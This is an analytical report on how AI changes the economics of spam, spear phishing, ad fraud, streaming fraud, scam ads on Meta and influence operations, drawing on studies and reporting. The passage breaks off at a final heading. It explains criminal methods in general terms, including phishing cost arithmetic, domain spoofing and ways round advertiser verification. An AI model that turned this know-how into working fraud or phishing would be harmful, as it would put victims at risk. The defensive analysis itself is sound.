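Filters made delivery difficult. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists. Of every 100,000 pharmacy messages sent to these accounts, about seven reached the inbox at Gmail, two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about 130. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, fewer than 24,000 of the campaign's messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half the people who received one would have had to click to produce the 10,522 visits. Most visitors must therefore have come from mailboxes with weaker filters.

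AI would not have solved this problem for Storm, which already varied every message automatically by filling templates with words from lists. Many providers also checked the sending machine, and better writing would not have helped a message pass that check. Of the infected machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared at some point on a widely used blacklist. Half of those that were added to the list after receiving their spamming orders were added within an hour and a half.

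### Why spammers replaced servers more easily than banks

Until November 2008, McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the servers that controlled six major botnets used to send spam. After a Washington Post investigation, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, and the infected machines stopped receiving commands. Google (2009) saw spam fall by 70%. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed a sharp drop in the mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers.

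Spam volume stayed down for about four months. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that it had returned to its old level by the second half of March. Google was selling spam filtering to businesses and ended the post with a sales pitch, so it had a reason to stress how resilient spammers were. But *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), an academic study that used data from a security vendor, also found that volume had recovered.

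The shutdown also removed the spam that was easiest to catch. Before the shutdown, Clayton's provider rejected as many as 900,000 messages in a day because their recipients did not exist. Afterwards, that check stopped only about 50,000 a day. Blacklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam, so customers who relied on them would have noticed less improvement than the headlines suggested.

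Levchenko and colleagues help explain why spammers could recover from losing a host. Over three months in 2010, they collected nearly a billion web links from spam for medicines, imitation luxury goods, counterfeit software and other goods, and placed more than 100 orders. Spammers could buy a new web address for under $1 and rent a server from about $30 a month. An account for taking card payments was much harder to get. The researchers could not find anyone who would provide one to such a seller in less than five days, and few banks wanted the business. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods in the study. That figure is weighted by how much spam advertised each shop, so it doesn't measure the banks' share of actual sales.

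Losing a bank account was also expensive. When a customer disputes a card payment, the seller's bank may have to cover it, so banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months. If an affiliate programme takes $1 million a month and its bank holds the 10% for six months, the bank has about $600,000 of the programme's money at any time. If the bank closes the account because the sales were illegal, the programme can lose all of that money.

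Brand owners and card networks soon tested whether this was a real weakness. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods. Brand owners began buying from the shops and reporting the sales to the card networks, which identified the seller's bank and could fine it if it did nothing. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 affiliate programmes through two years of test purchases and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

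The programmes themselves were harder to shut down. When an account went out of use without a complaint, 45% of the next orders went through a different bank and 18% failed. After a complaint, 69% went through a different bank and 21% failed. Complaints clearly led more sellers to switch banks, but on these figures they hardly changed how often sellers stopped taking payments altogether.

That average combines two trades with very different results. Among sellers of counterfeit software, the failure rate was 38% after a complaint and 18% without one, while among pharmacies it was 13% and 18%. The software figure rests on only 16 accounts, but the sellers' messages to one another support it. One programme told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM is the trade's name for counterfeit software).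 McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because one software company went after every programme and then after each new account. Complaints against pharmacies were more scattered.

The surviving sellers found ways around the pressure, though many of these drove customers away. Some pharmacies began to demand identity documents to keep out test buyers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Two programmes that sold software dropped the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Other sellers disguised their payments. In 2010 about 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct business code, but by mid-2012 close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. Some test orders may have failed only because the shop recognised the researchers, so the figures may overstate how many sellers lost their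 payment services.

The McColo shutdown and the payment campaign were not controlled experiments, and sellers adapted to both. Still, bank accounts are so much harder to replace than servers that the difference can guide defenders. A spammer who loses a server loses very little, while one who loses a bank account may lose weeks of sales and a large deposit. AI might help a seller forge the paperwork for a new account, but the seller would still need a bank willing to take the risk.

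### What AI adds to bulk spam

The share of spam that AI now writes is difficult to measure, because software cannot reliably tell AI text from human text. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) studied text-message scams that people had posted on Reddit. Scams that try to start a conversation, such as romance approaches and messages supposedly sent to a wrong number, rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT became widely available. The timing suggests that AI may have played a part, but the study could not separate human from AI messages or estimate how much AI had contributed. A reliable estimate of AI's share would still not measure how much money the scams made.

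AI weakens filters that look for familiar wording. More than 95% of the scams in the Reddit collection resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure, which makes them hard to match by their text. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier work in which traditional filters performed significantly worse on messages that a language model had rephrased.

Defenders can use the same technology. That study tested two large language models on a collection of 3,300 real emails and 19,800 AI-made variants. They detected phishing well without special training, but had more trouble telling ordinary spam from legitimate mail, partly because people disagree about what counts as spam. This limits how strict a provider's filter can be before it blocks too much of its customers' legitimate mail.

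Sender authentication checks where a message came from, so it doesn't depend on judging the text. Under the SPF standard, the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. A second standard, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. A third, DMARC, lets the owner tell receivers to reject a message if neither check confirms the domain that the reader sees. Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three in February 2024.

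If a bank has set up these checks properly, a criminal cannot easily send mail that appears to come from the bank's exact domain, however well AI writes it. But the checks only establish which domain a message came from. A criminal can register a similar-looking domain that passes them, or steal the password to a real account and send from that.

Defenders are ahead in bulk spam. Text has cost spammers almost nothing since at least 2008, and most of their costs and risks come from steps that better text does little to change. The measurements behind this judgement are good but old, and prices and filters have changed since. AI could change this by making delivery cheaper, for instance by helping criminals infect many more machines. Some operators will still make money, as Storm's probably did, but they need hijacked machines and a cooperative bank as well as a willingness to break the rules.

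### Where AI removes the limit

In personalised phishing, or spear phishing, the attacker finds out where a person works, what interests them and whom they trust, then writes a message tailored to convince them. This used to take a skilled person's time for each message, so most people were not worth targeting.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared AI with skilled attackers by sending emails to human subjects. In the control group, 12% of the emails led to a click, compared with 54% of the emails by human experts and 54% of those that an AI system researched and wrote without help. When a person could correct the AI's work, the figure was 56%.

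AI therefore matched the experts but did not beat them. For an attacker who already had experts, it mainly lowers the added cost, c. For one who could afford only generic messages, it may also raise the gross gain, g, by making the messages as good as an expert's. The trial used models from 2024, and current ones are considerably more capable, so its results are more likely to understate than overstate what AI can do.

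*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier study in which nearly 10% of recipients gave up their login details, a step closer to theft than a click. AI-written emails worked as well as human-written ones. People who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible, even after awareness training. This weakens the case for training as a defence and gives attackers a reason to return to the same victims.

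In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media data as more realistic and less suspicious than samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing emails. Among the AI emails, the more personal a message seemed, the less suspicious people found it. Participants had been asked to judge the emails, whereas a busy person at work might be easier to fool or might not read the message. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of AI's writing from the effect of the personal details.

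A made-up example shows why the cost matters so much more here than in bulk spam. Suppose one target in ten gives up a password, as in the earlier study, and the criminal turns one password in fifty into a theft of $2,000. Each message is then worth $4 on average. If a skilled person paid $20 an hour spends half an hour on it, the message costs $10 and the criminal loses $6. If AI does the research and writing for five cents, the criminal gains $3.95. Before AI, this fraud was possible but profitable only against people with much more to steal.

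The lower cost also makes defence harder. With a human writer, a criminal needs more than $10 from each message, so even modest defences can make an attack unprofitable. At five cents a message, defenders would have to eliminate almost 99% of the $4 gain to make it unprofitable. One detector in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism* identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails in a test. That would be just enough in this example, if it worked as well against criminals who could test their messages on it first.

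Removing a model's refusals probably adds little to this advantage. One project covered in the same review used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two hosted models, to write more than 600 personalised emails aimed at British Members of Parliament, for less than a cent each. A phishing email can look just like an ordinary business email, so a model has little basis for refusing to write one. The law against fraud is the constraint that matters, and a rival that obeys it can't respond with phishing emails of its own.

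Attackers are therefore ahead in personalised phishing, at least until the victim responds. There is fairly strong evidence that AI can replace the skilled labour of writing the message, but only weak evidence on how much more money criminals now make, because the trials end when the victim clicks or enters a password. Some frauds also need weeks of conversation. People still do this work in many scam operations, although AI can take over more of it. Filters remain useful, but criminals can avoid them by using text messages or scam ads on social platforms.

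The next step likely to limit profit is getting the money out. A bank can stop a theft by noticing an unusual login or by freezing a transfer before the criminal can move the money on. It can also delay a first payment to an unfamiliar account or call the customer back on a known number, and rules that make banks repay victims give them more reason to do so. These checks work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message. In the worked example, though, a bank that stopped nine thefts in ten would still leave the criminal a profit of 35 cents per message, and sending another thousand messages would cost only $50.

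## Checking who profits from ad fraud and scam ads

Email providers filter spam because it annoys their customers and earns them nothing. In online advertising, intermediaries earn money by delivering ads, so each may lose revenue by stopping a fraud. An intermediary is a platform, bank, ad exchange or telephone network that an operation must pass through.

Some criminals fake an audience and collect money from advertisers who believe people saw their ads. Others buy real ads to cheat the people who see them. Businesses that lose money to fake audiences can move their budgets elsewhere, but the victims of scam ads are mostly members of the public, who pay the platform nothing and have much less power over it.

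### How a fake audience earns money

When someone opens a web page with space for an ad, software offers that space to one or more ad exchanges, which auction it while the page loads. The offer, called a bid request, names the site and describes the visitor's device. Advertisers' software bids, and the winner's ad appears. The payment passes through a buying platform, an exchange and often a reseller before it reaches the site, and each company keeps a share. In 2020, PwC traced this money for ISBA, a British advertisers' association, and found that publishers received about half of what advertisers had spent.

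The buyer doesn't see the page or the visitor, so a fraudster can lie about both. Fake traffic comes from bots, software that opens pages and plays ads with nobody watching. In domain spoofing, the fraudster names a well-known newspaper's site in the bid request, but the ad loads on an empty page. If a thousand views sell for $1 on an unknown site and $10 on the newspaper's, spoofing earns the fraudster ten times as much from the same bots.

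The Methbot ring combined these lies between 2014 and 2016. According to US prosecutors, it rented more than 1,900 servers in data centres, spoofed more than 5,000 domains, and leased over 650,000 internet addresses and disguised them as those of home users. Its software moved a fake mouse, scrolled down pages and stopped videos midway without using generative AI.

White Ops, the security company that exposed Methbot, estimated that the ring was making $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, it would have made $7 million within three days. Prosecutors later said that businesses had paid more than $7 million for the fake views over the whole scheme. Their total may be low because prosecutors count what they can prove, but a gap this large is a good reason to distrust estimates that multiply the number of ads by a typical price.

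A related operation called 3ve, which ran until 2018, was harder to block because much of its traffic came from real homes. It infected more than 1.7 million computers and opened hidden browser windows on them. Prosecutors said it cost businesses more than $29 million. The FBI, Google, White Ops and others worked together to take down its infrastructure. In 2021, a US court sentenced Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, to ten years in prison.

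### How ads.txt closed one route

Publishers and advertisers both lost money to spoofing, so they had good reason to cooperate against it. In 2017 the Financial Times found sellers on at least ten exchanges offering ad space falsely labelled as its own, and valued that space at about £1 million a month. The same year IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for the ad industry, introduced ads.txt, a public file on a site's domain that lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space and their account numbers. A buyer offered space on ft.com can check ft.com's file and refuse to bid if the seller's account is missing.

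*A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) followed the standard's adoption for 15 months. Among the 100,000 most popular sites, more than 60% of those that sold ads by auction had published an ads.txt file. Exchanges and advertisers generally seemed to respect the lists, although some major exchanges still bought space from unauthorised sellers. This is good evidence that spoofing a popular site became harder, but it doesn't show how much less fraudsters earned in total.

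The file shows who may sell a site's ad space, but not whether the site has human visitors or is worth advertising on. A fraudster can build a site and publish a valid file for it. Other fraudsters persuaded real publishers to add a dishonest reseller to their lists of authorized sellers, which had often grown too long for anyone to check. Fraud also spread through mobile apps and internet-connected televisions, where equivalent standards arrived later.

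Generative AI makes it cheaper to fill a site with plausible pages. In 2025 the ad-measurement company DoubleVerify described a network of more than 200 AI-made sites, some with names resembling those of established news and sports outlets. HUMAN (formerly White Ops) reported another scheme that year, SlopAds, which used 224 Android apps with 38 million downloads and produced 2.3 billion bid requests a day at its peak. The apps behaved normally for people who found them in the app store, and loaded hidden fraud software only for those who had arrived through one of the operators' ads. This made the fraud harder to detect for researchers who downloaded the apps directly from the store.

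HUMAN chose the name partly because the apps looked mass-produced and partly because the operators ran AI-themed services. Both are weak evidence that AI built the apps. The 2.3 billion figure counts requests, not all of which led to sales. AI has clearly lowered the added cost, c, of making a site or app that passes a casual inspection. Whether it has raised fraudsters' profits is unknown, because they still need traffic that looks human and an exchange that will pay them.

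### Streaming fraud and Deezer

Music services face a similar fraud. Most put subscribers' money into a pool and divide it according to each rights holder's share of plays, so a fake play takes money from musicians whose songs people chose. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million this way. According to the indictment, he calculated that 1,040 automated accounts, each playing about 636 songs, would generate 661,440 plays a day. At half a cent a play, that comes to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

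The services would have noticed if those accounts had played only a handful of songs, so Smith needed a huge catalogue to spread the plays across. Prosecutors say he got hundreds of thousands of songs from the head of an AI music company. Few people could have written or bought that much music without AI.

Figures from Deezer, a French streaming service, show how quickly such catalogues can grow. In January 2025 it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 10% of uploads. By November the figure was 50,000, or 34%. Deezer (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of plays. Deezer judged up to 85% of their plays in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with about 8% across its whole catalogue.

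If the 85% figure still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up less than 0.5% of all plays. Measuring success by uploads would make AI music appear to be taking over the service.

Deezer labels AI tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and excludes fraudulent plays from payment. Keeping a track out of recommendations means fewer real listeners find it, but it does not stop a bot programmed to play it. Refusing to pay for the bot's plays removes the fraudster's gain. Uploads have kept rising anyway, probably because uploading costs almost nothing and distributors send the same track to many services, some of which may still pay. Deezer can count only the fraud it detects, and it sells its detection technology, so its figures deserve some caution. They still clearly support controlling payment rather than production.

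### What Meta's documents show about scam ads

A criminal who buys ads has an easier job than a spammer, because the platform delivers the ads and helps find the people most likely to respond. The best evidence of how much a platform earns from such ads comes from internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters reported on the documents in November and December 2025, in stories collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

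In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. They estimated that the subset with clear signs of fraud got 15 billion views a day and brought in about $7 billion a year.

Dividing one estimate by the other gives a price of roughly $1.30 per thousand appearances of a scam ad. At 2008 market prices for sending spam, a spammer with Storm's delivery rate would have paid more than $1 for each message that reached a Gmail inbox. The comparison is crude, because people scroll past ads and other mail providers filtered less strictly than Gmail, but it shows why a fraudster might prefer ads to spam.

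Meta's system predicted how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and banned those it scored at 95% or more. If the scores were accurate, about 90 out of 100 advertisers scored at 90% were committing fraud, and all 100 could keep advertising. A platform that relied on bans alone would choose a 95% threshold only if it thought banning one honest advertiser was as bad as letting 19 fraudulent ones stay. Meta was also lenient with repeat offenders. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes.

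Besides using bans, Meta charged suspected scammers more to win an ad auction, so that they would win fewer. If the price rose by 25%, for example, Meta's revenue from them would fall only if they bought over 20% fewer ads. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which suggests that the policy reduced fraud. But a higher price mostly drives out the scams that earn the least per view, and leaves the ones that take the most money from their victims.

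In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was also not allowed to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. That limit included revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had written to colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

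Meta disputes the overall picture. Stone said the documents "present a selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company later found the true share was lower, but he declined to give the figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

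The criticism of the 10% figure is plausible, and nobody should treat it as a measurement. The fall in user reports is harder to interpret, because it may mean that people saw fewer scams or that they stopped reporting them after getting no answer. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudsters' messages. The evidence for Meta's caution about revenue is stronger than the evidence for any total, because it comes from several documents about actual decisions.

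China offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on advertising to foreigners on Meta's platforms. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and readmitted new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered Meta to disband it. Other things may have changed, but the figures suggest that Meta could reduce banned advertising substantially when it tried.

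Meta's own AI can help scammers write ads. A Reuters reporter placed ads promising an improbable 10% weekly return, using accounts that intermediaries rented out for $30 or less. Meta's ad software offered him ten variants with AI-generated people and text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined them, and his original ads still reached more than 20,000 users. A scammer offered the same variants would not need an open-weight model or have to remove a model's refusals.

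### Taiwan's test of advertiser verification

Advertiser verification checks the identity of whoever pays for an ad before it runs. Without it, a banned advertiser can return under another name. Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020 and had verified more than 90% of them by 2025. Meta estimated that doing the same would cost about $2 billion, and that it might also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers who remained unverified. It decided to verify everyone only where the law required it, according to the Reuters story republished in Carrier Management, an insurance trade magazine.

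Taiwan became one of the few places to require platforms to verify advertisers. The government had first told platforms to verify financial advertisers, and was dissatisfied with Meta's response. Its Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024, and Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* records that the digital ministry then designated four foreign ad platform operators that had to comply. Meta's staff understood that the company faced a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, so the company hurried to verify its advertisers.

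Before the rule, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's rules on false advertising or banned products. Meta's tests in markets with mandatory verification, including Taiwan and Singapore, found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry credited stricter regulation with much larger cuts over about a year, of 96% in investment scam ads and 94% in ads impersonating people.

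Both can be true, because the ministry counted two kinds of scam that it had targeted heavily, and verification was only one of its measures. It had also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform and opened a website where the public could report them. The 29% figure is the better guide to the effect of verification alone, at least at first. The ministry has an interest in showing that its law works, but Meta had little reason to exaggerate the benefit of a rule it was resisting elsewhere.

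Many of the blocked ads ran in other countries instead. For example, if a scammer has $1,000 to spend on ads in Taiwan, Malaysia and Japan, and Taiwan requires verification, Meta's software can spend all of it in the other two. Meta's staff observed this rerouting in experiments and wrote that the harm to consumers moved along with the revenue. The published figures do not show how much moved, so nobody outside the company can say how much Taiwan's rule reduced fraud worldwide.

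Criminals can also evade verification where it applies. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese business found people selling fake and stolen accounts, and others using AI to forge documents that a verification check might require. A criminal can also rent an account from someone who has passed the check. These evasions cost money and give investigators more people to trace, so verification raises both c and p, though it doesn't make fraud impossible.

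Taiwan's enforcement has been much milder than its threats, and the prospect of enormous fines seems to have achieved more than the fines themselves. In spring 2025, Taiwan News reported that police were complaining of an "endless loop" of takedown requests and the absence of any penalty. That May, Taiwan fined Meta for the first time, charging it NT$1 million (about $33,000) for not disclosing who was behind certain ads, according to Taipei Times (2025). Focus Taiwan reported a fine of NT$15 million the next month over 23 similar cases. Taiwan's fines against Meta in 2025 totaled about $590,000, less than 0.2% of what the company had been earning each year from rule-breaking ads there.

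### What regulators and courts did in 2026

In August 2026 Taiwan fined Meta twice more, NT$5 million each time. One fine concerned the disclosure of AI-generated or deepfake images of people in ads, and the other concerned Meta's duty to act on fraudulent ads. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within the required 24 hours, according to the news site 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. That is a good record, but it covers only ads that somebody had already found and reported.

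Opposition legislators thought the ministry was still too lenient. In 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, they cited NT$164.3 billion in fraud losses over two years, said that 90% of scam ads came from Meta's platforms, and put the average fine at NT$31,000 (roughly $1,000) a case. The loss figure covers fraud in general, not just scam ads.

Meta says it removed more than 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026 and disabled over 40,000 ad accounts (蘇, 2026, *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告*). These numbers could reflect better detection, more scammers or both, but they show that verification had not stopped criminals from trying to run scam ads.

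The European Union may prove a much larger test. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk from scam ads, including those that use AI to impersonate public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Its investigation found millions of deceptive ads with billions of views in the EU. The remedies it suggested include verifying advertisers, making reporting easier and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings.

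American courts have so far put less pressure on Meta. A federal judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in investor losses. The plaintiffs claimed that Meta's AI tools had enabled the pump-and-dump schemes. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that the judge relied on a recent ruling that federal securities law bars such state-law claims. In August a judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in another suit, which concerned scammers who impersonated two financial professionals, according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

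MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports that Facebook users in another case have asked a federal appeals court to let their suit continue, arguing that Meta can keep scammers out. In September, three people who say they lost money to fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes filed a new suit. For now, victims in the United States cannot count on a court to make Meta repay their losses.

### When the intermediary earns from the abuse

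The sums that Meta faced help explain why it moved slowly:

| What is at stake for Meta | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud | about $7 billion a year |
| Revenue it might lose by blocking unverified advertisers | up to $7.9 billion a year |
| Cost of verifying all advertisers | about $2 billion |
| Fines it expected over scam ads | up to $1 billion |
| Largest fine the EU could impose | more than $12 billion |

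The $7.9 billion is 4.8% of Meta's 2024 revenue, and the EU maximum is 6% of its 2025 revenue, which exceeded $200 billion. Delay was profitable given the fines Meta expected. In a November 2024 document, staff noted that six months of revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads was $3.5 billion, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. A fine near the EU maximum would exceed that revenue, but the Commission rarely has to impose one that large and may impose none.

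The banks that closed spammers' accounts after complaints gave up only small fees. A platform that runs a scam ad keeps the whole price of the ad, while the victim bears the loss. The platform also controls the data needed to measure the problem. When Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public Ad Library for scams, Meta's staff ran the same searches and deleted what they found. Meta points out that the deletions removed real scams, but they also made the library a poor sample of the ads users were seeing.

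Revenue only partly determines what an intermediary does. Google also depends on advertising, yet it chose to verify its advertisers years before most governments asked. Meta has reasons to act too, because scams drive away users and legitimate advertisers. In 2022 its staff concentrated on scams that impersonated celebrities and brands, because those scams upset people whose business Meta wanted and who had more influence than ordinary victims.

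How much a scammer gains from AI depends heavily on the platform. Scammers can use AI to make the fake celebrity, the ad copy and perhaps the forged identity papers, but the platform decides whether the ad runs and what it costs. There is strong evidence that scam ads have been profitable, because criminals kept buying them in enormous quantities, even at penalty prices. There is much less evidence on how much of that profit came from AI.

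Taiwan's experience also suggests how the advantage might shrink. Meta's staff warned in briefing notes for Zuckerberg that when one country's rules push scams into other countries, regulators in those countries are likely to crack down too. As more large markets require verification, the platform has fewer places to send the blocked ads and can recover less revenue from them.

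## Telling output from effect in influence operations

Scammers who buy ads can tell whether the ads work from the money that comes in. The people who run an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it, have no comparable measure. They may want readers to distrust Ukraine or stay home on election day, but they can rarely tell whether readers do. So they count posts, and other people repeat those counts as measures of influence.

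People running an influence operation make content, build accounts or websites to publish it, get it in front of real people, and try to change what those people think or do. AI has made content much cheaper and has begun to make accounts cheaper too. But any gain in votes or influence comes from the last step, which researchers have measured least.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence on content comes from DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Then they began rewriting stories with OpenAI's GPT-3. They revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes to them, including one about an article's cynical tone toward the US government and NATO.

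Because the site switched to AI suddenly, *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could compare its output before and after, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months alone would have exaggerated the difference.

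The range of topics grew too. Wack and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each article spread over 28 topics, with 0 meaning an article about a single topic. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which shows that a typical article mixed more topics, but not that the site as a whole covered more. The operators' new sources are better evidence of a wider range. They could now take stories from Fox News and from Russian-language state media, because the model translated them and added the slant. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

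To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore lowered the added cost, c, of each article without clearly making it less convincing.

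The survey could not show whether the site gained influence, because participants were paid to read its articles, while DC Weekly's operators had to persuade people to read them. Something else at the site may also have changed in the same week. The stories that did spread were not the mass-produced ones. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a false DC Weekly story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the rewritten news mostly served to make the site look genuine. That is useful, but nothing in the study suggests that publishing 2.4 times as much rewritten news makes a false story spread 2.4 times as far.

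### The case for distribution as the limiting step

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that cheap content would change little. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, they write that getting false material into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does nothing to reduce the cost of distribution, which makes distribution the limiting step.

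Their main example is an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and moved the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark that made it look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reposted it. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well, and a digital artist could have made a better fake in ten minutes.

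In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive. For each of the 39 that were, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They add that even when falsehoods reach people, those people mostly accept the ones that fit what they already believe. Additional falsehoods therefore compete for the same small group of willing readers.

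The collection contains only the cases that somebody noticed, so it cannot show how often people were fooled without finding out. The cost comparison is also less convincing for large numbers of fakes. At $200 each, a thousand different fakes would cost $200,000 without AI, so the saving would matter to an operation that needed a constant supply of new material, though whether influence operations need that much is a separate question.

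A set of posts by Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, comes close to an experiment on how output relates to effect. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), someone in the network generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Audience size may not explain the whole difference, since the first account had about 700 times as many followers but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The use of AI explains none of the difference, because AI wrote both tweets.

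Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, seeks an audience for fake material made with free AI tools by emailing it to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asking them to investigate whether it is real. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the operators want a real outlet to publish the material, even if only to debunk it.

### What Russian accounts changed in 2016

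The most careful study of the last step predates generative AI. During the 2016 US election, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, posed as Americans on social media. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users, collected in April 2016 and again just before the election, and records of how they said they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified the posts that Twitter later traced to foreign influence campaigns.

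They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post, but 1% of the people in the study accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The typical user's feed contained none. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly went to people who already supported Donald Trump.

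Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote among these users, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, even a rise of 0.78 points among them would have added less than 0.2 points to Trump's share of the whole vote.

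The study covers only one platform and leaves out the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. It also measures exposure by the posts in people's feeds, which they may not have seen. Because exposure was not randomly assigned, other differences between people who saw many Russian posts and people who saw few could hide a real effect. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the election.

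Making text easier to produce would have done little to reduce the concentration of exposure to Russian content. By election day, 75–80% of that exposure came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow, and 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds. The agency already had many accounts that added little to what people saw. To reach new people, it needed Americans outside its usual audience to share its posts.

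### What operators use AI for

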